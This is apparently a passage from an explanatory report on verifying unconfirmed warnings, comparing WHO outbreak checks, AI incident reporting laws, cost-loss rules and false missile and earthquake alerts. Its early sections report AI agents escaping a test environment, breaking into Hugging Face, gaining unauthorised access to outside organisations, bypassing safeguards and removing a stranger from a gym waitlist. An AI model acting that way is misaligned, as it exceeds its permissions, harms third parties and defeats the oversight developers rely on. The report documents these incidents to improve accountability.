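All three stories were plausible, so a model scoring them for plausibility might have accepted them all. The corrections came from the people who had told the story or written the program, and in Moltbook's case largely from the site's records.

### Who holds the evidence

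When an AI agent acts on someone else's property, the owner may have a separate record of what it did. Eastern Eye describes an agent that apparently removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia so its user could have the place. A checker could ask the gym, since the user did not control its booking system.

In a larger case from July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies confirmed the incident. Each had its own logs, and Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, so their confirmation is much stronger evidence than a large number of screenshots. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, classed the incident and two other recent ones as Level 2 on its scale of loss of control.

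Most incidents have no outside victim, so only the user and the developer have records. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reports that in September the two companies were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed safeguards or acted without permission. That is many times the Observatory's total, though the two counts surely use different definitions.

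A company may not have read the records it holds. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A developer may therefore honestly say it knows of no such incident when its model has been involved in one.

Matias and Zhang are also concerned about models that anyone can download and run. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that a computer worm could use such a model to change its tactics as it moved between machines. If a downloaded model misbehaves on a private computer, its developer has no log of the event, and anyone checking the report can ask only the user.

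### What the law makes developers answer

WHO can ask a health ministry to verify a rumour, and the ministry must at least acknowledge the request within a day. No organisation has that power over AI developers worldwide, but some laws now require developers to report certain incidents.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, for serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the Act's general reporting rules |
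| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, for critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, for safety incidents | The state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

The European law comes closest to WHO's arrangement, because the AI Office, like WHO, can ask questions. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act requires providers to answer, and the Commission can fine those that refuse or give misleading information, whereas WHO has no such penalty for a ministry. But the AI Office sets the deadline in each request, and no rule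 requires a first reply within a day.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient. The Commission was still pursuing the matter in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

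The companies may not have had to answer at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's report to the Commission. One likely reason for the doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. If that reading is right, the law is weakest in the cases where the companies' own records matter most.

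*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) names SB 53 among the laws that address loss of control, but as enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It counts a model deceiving its developer only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Deleted emails and databases, which make up much of the Observatory's list, would not qualify. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from companies, but it does not appear to oblige developers to respond to public reports.

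None of these laws obliges a company to answer an editor at the AI Incident Database or a researcher at the Observatory. The Observatory wants governments to require companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International. That would produce more official reports, but it would not settle whether a particular post on X was genuine unless someone could ask the company about the post and demand the log. The EU partly provides for this, because the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

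Until more routes of that kind exist, trackers could at least record what happened when they asked, as WHO does when a government supplies no information. The word "allegedly" in a title does not show whether the developer denied the incident, refused to discuss it or was never asked about it.

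## When to warn before a report is confirmed

When a developer or a health ministry does not answer, the people holding an unconfirmed report still have to decide whether to tell anyone. Waiting for certainty gives an outbreak more time to spread. If cases double every week, they quadruple during a two-week check.

Much of the time in which a warning would be useful has usually passed before checking starts. Grein and colleagues found that, among outbreaks WHO's verification team circulated reports on in 1997–99, the median time from onset to first report was 13 to 15 days for cholera and haemorrhagic fevers, and more than 50 days for acute respiratory illness. WHO must then wait for the government to reply to its verification request. In 2022, 66% of replies arrived within 24 to 48 hours, according to PAHO.

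PAHO's *Event Surveillance* explains that staff do not consider a risk assessment complete until the country has verified the event. If WHO warned nobody until then, a ministry could delay a warning indefinitely by not responding. To avoid this, WHO first tells some people that it is checking a report, and tells everyone only later.

### WHO's restricted list and its public page

In the late 1990s, WHO emailed the Outbreak Verification List every week to about 800 subscribers, including its own staff, other UN agencies, national health authorities and aid organisations. The list could include events that WHO was still checking. Disease Outbreak News, a page on WHO's website, was open to everyone and carried only outbreaks that officials had confirmed. Many events appeared first on the list and later on the page.

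WHO typically added a new event to its list three days after first hearing of it. In a survey of subscribers, 70% called the list their first source of information about a particular event. Fewer than 1% of listed events later proved impossible to substantiate. Some critics wanted WHO to publish everything and let readers judge. Grein and colleagues replied that most health workers abroad lacked the time and networks to judge the reports themselves. Others complained that the public heard too late, but WHO accepted the delay to avoid releasing false information.

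A secure website, the Event Information Site, now serves the same purpose as the old list. PAHO's *Acute public health events assessed by the Alert and Response Operations teams* (2020) describes it as a channel to each country's office for the International Health Regulations. In an average month, WHO made ten postings to the site and published five public notices, according to PAHO's slides. WHO's *Alert and response* describes the site as accessible to states, so aid organisations, which received the list, may now have to wait for the public notice.

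WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* now covers "confirmed and potential" events, so a notice there is no longer proof that an outbreak took place. One of the grounds for publishing is high public concern that could disrupt travel or trade, so a hoax that caused enough alarm could, in principle, appear there as a potential event. Anyone who copies a notice, including an AI system that summarises it, should include whether the event is confirmed or potential.

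### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting on uncertain information. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would avert if the event is real. Doing nothing loses *pL* on average, and acting costs *C* whether or not the event is real. Acting is therefore better when

p > C / L

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, is a recent example of work that uses this ratio.

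Suppose a newspaper reports that chickens are dying on a farm, and officials suspect bird flu. Of WHO's 2004 bird flu rumours, 22.5% proved true, so we use that as the starting probability. The costs and losses below are invented.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if real | Act if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone a local vet | $50 | $100,000 | 0.05% |
| Send samples to a laboratory | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
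| Ban the country's poultry | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |

At a probability of 22.5%, officials should make the call and send the samples but not impose the ban. The call and the samples avert only the damage that officials would prevent by learning of a real outbreak sooner.

Suppose the laboratory test detects 80% of true cases and gives a false positive in 1% of healthy birds. A positive result raises the probability to 96%, which justifies the ban. A negative result lowers it to 5.5%, still above the 1% threshold for sending samples, so officials should send another. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, a second negative lowers the probability to 1.2% and a third to 0.2%, so they can stop testing after the third.

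If officials follow the rule, more than three-quarters of the first shipments will turn up nothing. Those shipments are still justified, because a rule that never led to a wasted test would also miss real outbreaks.

### What a hoax can cost

If the newspaper story is a hoax, a health agency that follows the rule loses $50 if the vet's answer settles the matter and $15,050 if it also has to test three rounds of samples. Banning poultry because of the story would cost the country $20 million, about 1,300 times the larger sum. A ban is also harder to reverse than phone calls and tests, because buyers who have found another supplier may not come back when it ends.

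A quick test also strengthens the case for delaying the ban. Suppose the laboratory needs three days, as it did in Cambodia in 2004, and a ban imposed three days late would avert $36 million in damage instead of $40 million. An immediate ban costs $20 million whether or not the report is true. Waiting costs nothing if the report is false and $24 million if it is true ($20 million for the ban and $4 million in extra damage). Waiting is therefore cheaper unless the probability that the report is true is above 83%, assuming the test is conclusive. This matters most for diseases so dangerous that the basic rule would justify drastic steps at a very low probability, because a hoaxer can always name such a disease. The right comparison is between acting now and acting after the test, so the loss from waiting is only the damage done in between.

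The rule gives the wrong answer when one party decides and another pays. A government that bans a neighbour's poultry might lose only $1 million itself, so its own threshold would be 2.5%, and a rumour with a 22.5% chance of being true would be enough to justify the ban. WHO's duty to consult the affected country before acting partly protects that country, but it does not bind the neighbour.

When hoaxes arrive by the hundred, even quick checks delay work on other reports. That delay should count against making each call, so the threshold for calling rises as the queue grows. The two-list system still fits the rule well, because a restricted notice mainly prompts calls, tests and closer monitoring at clinics, whereas a public one can lead to bans.

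### Stating probability, confidence and sources

People who receive an unconfirmed warning can apply the cost-loss rule only if they know how likely the event is. US intelligence agencies have had rules for stating likelihood since 2007, partly because of the 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons that relied on Curveball. That assessment used levels of confidence without explaining them, and in 2004 Congress required agencies to express uncertainty properly (National Intelligence University, 2024).

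The current rules are in Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of seven terms, each with a fixed range:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
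| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the source material. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible deception, and separate what the sources reported from what the analysts assumed.

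Under these rules, an assessment of the chicken story would read something like this: "It is unlikely (20–45%) that the farm has bird flu. Confidence is low because the only source is a newspaper that names neither the farmer nor a vet, and nobody has tested the birds. A laboratory result would change this judgement."

A warning should give the recommended step next to the probability, because "unlikely" sounds like a reason to do nothing, even though at that probability the cost-loss rule favours testing the birds at once.

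ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the most original source that is fit to use, so ten articles copied from one would lead back to a single citation. It also encourages them to summarise the whole set of sources, including its weaknesses, which sources matter most, and which meaningfully support or contradict one another. Agencies must keep a copy of anything that may vanish, such as a web post, for at least a year. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI standardised how agencies cite public and commercial data, including AI services.

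Two provisions limit what outsiders gain from this. In a crisis, analysts may send out a report without its sources and take up to 30 days to reissue it with them, by which time an outbreak alert would be long out of date. Agencies also remove the sourcing information before releasing a report to the public. They do this to protect secrets, but disease networks and AI incident trackers mostly use public material and have much less reason to do the same.

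### How readers understand the words

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the seven-term scale on 924 people. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers scored each person by how much their range overlapped the official one. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the directive defines it as 5–20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

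Readers who saw only the words scored 32% on average, while those who also saw the range in brackets after the term scored 66%. A link to the full table and a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped much less. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened such a link only about one time in eight. Agreement was lowest for "unlikely", the term that fits most early rumours.

The participants were volunteers from the public, more than half of them Australian, so officials who read such reports every day might do better. Even so, a network that issues warnings should print the numbers beside the terms every time, because they add only a few characters. Directive 203 prescribes the terms but doesn't require analysts to include the numbers.

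Confidence levels have worked less well. The National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 but not released until 2024, found that the directive had never defined them. Agencies applied different criteria, most reports seemed to default to "moderate", and senior readers told the agencies that the levels confused them. This may have improved since, but a small monitoring team is safer leaving out the level and giving the reason for its confidence, such as "one newspaper, no samples".

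### Hawaii's missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave a timeline of the alert to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill by phoning the day shift, posing as the US military's Pacific Command |
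| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a live alert to phones, televisions and radios |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, televisions and radios |

The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer reported hearing only "this is not a drill". The others in the room understood that it was an exercise. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was elsewhere. The software listed live and test alerts in the same menu and showed the same confirmation prompt before sending either.

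The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. Cancelling the alert stopped equipment from passing it on but did not remove it from phones that had already displayed it or send an all-clear. Nobody had written a procedure for a false alert, so staff had to work out which type of message to use and call the federal agency that runs the alert system. Meanwhile, the governor could not repost the denial until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password, and worried callers jammed the agency's phone lines.

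The agency then required that two officers approve every alert and test and that supervisors be told about drills. It also prepared a correction message in advance and asked its supplier to separate the test software from the live system more clearly. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the FCC would recommend sending corrections over every system that had carried the false alert.

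McGinnis correctly argued that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one officer had misunderstood. But two officers who hear the same phone call are not independent sources, and a more convincing call from an impostor might have fooled both. Calling Pacific Command back on a known number would have been a stronger check, because its staff already knew there was no missile.

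### An earthquake that did not happen

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, phones in California and Nevada received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the warning reached phones hundreds of miles away. Staff on watch checked the data and removed the event from the website, and at 8:45 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced on X that the earthquake had not happened, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025).

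No person approves these alerts, because shaking can arrive within seconds. The system instead requires signals from at least four sensors, and FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that this condition was met. The software mistook readings from five stations for an earthquake. USGS's *Updates ShakeAlert False Alert M5.9 Earthquake near Carson City, NV* (2026) explains that three of the stations shared a faulty communications link, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth picked up local noise. The five readings therefore came from three separate sources, one fewer than the minimum, but the software would have needed to recognise the shared fault within seconds to count them that way.

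A low threshold still makes sense for this alert. People who receive it have to drop, take cover and hold on, which takes a minute, whereas a missile warning can send a whole state into panic. A false earthquake alert probably does more harm by leading some people to ignore the next one.

### Sending the correction wherever the report went

People copy early warnings, so a correction has to reach the copies. USGS deleted the reported Nevada earthquake from its websites and data feeds, and the event's page stated that it did not occur, according to The Washington Times (2025). Keeping a page with that notice is better than removing the page, because a search for the event would otherwise find only the copies and no correction from the original source.

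Databases can lag well behind official findings. USGS published the causes of the false alert on 13 January 2026, but in June the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* still stated that officials were investigating. The entry correctly recorded that there had been no earthquake, so the harm was small. But it lists the alert as an AI system failure, while USGS attributed it to a communications fault, a broken instrument and noise, which software safeguards did not catch. Someone counting AI failures would want to know those causes before including it.

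The US notice calling one of the Iraqi sources a fabricator failed for a similar reason, because nobody recalled his report. A warning that people might copy should therefore carry a permanent identifier, and any correction should go to everyone who received the original, under the same identifier. Recipients can then find every entry that depends on the warning.

AI systems need a list of withdrawn reports more than people do, because a person may remember that a report turned out to be false. A system that looks up documents can check each report's identifier against the list before using the report. Its earlier summaries need the same check, since they may still contain the false claim after someone corrects the original. If a model learned the claim in training, its operator can only supply the list with each request, have other software check the model's answers, or wait for the developer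 to retrain it.

### Drills with planted false signals

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a disease network tested its staff with invented outbreak reports and counted how many they passed on. Researchers have tested AI readers with planted fakes, but those results do not show how well analysts would do or how quickly a network would withdraw a fake that got through.

Hawaii's emergency management agency ran six missile drills in the eight days before its false missile alert, far more than normal, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). FCC investigators concluded that frequent drills without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely. Other agencies usually schedule their drills in advance. The FCC's final report recommended limiting unannounced drills and supervising any that are held, according to the Honolulu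 Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

The Hawaii drills also taught the wrong skill for catching hoaxes. They tested whether officers would send an alert after a call about a missile, so officers gained nothing by questioning the call. In a drill against fabricated signals, organisers should score staff on whether they checked the report with someone it names.

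Staff who expect planted reports might dismiss a real one as a drill. The organisers can reduce this risk by requiring the same first check on every report, even one that staff suspect is a test. A supervisor on duty should know which reports are fake, and the software should be unable to send them outside the test.

Networks also need to practice issuing corrections. With its partners' agreement, a network could send them a test notice containing a wrong case count, correct it an hour later, and check the next day which databases, dashboards and AI summaries still showed the wrong count.
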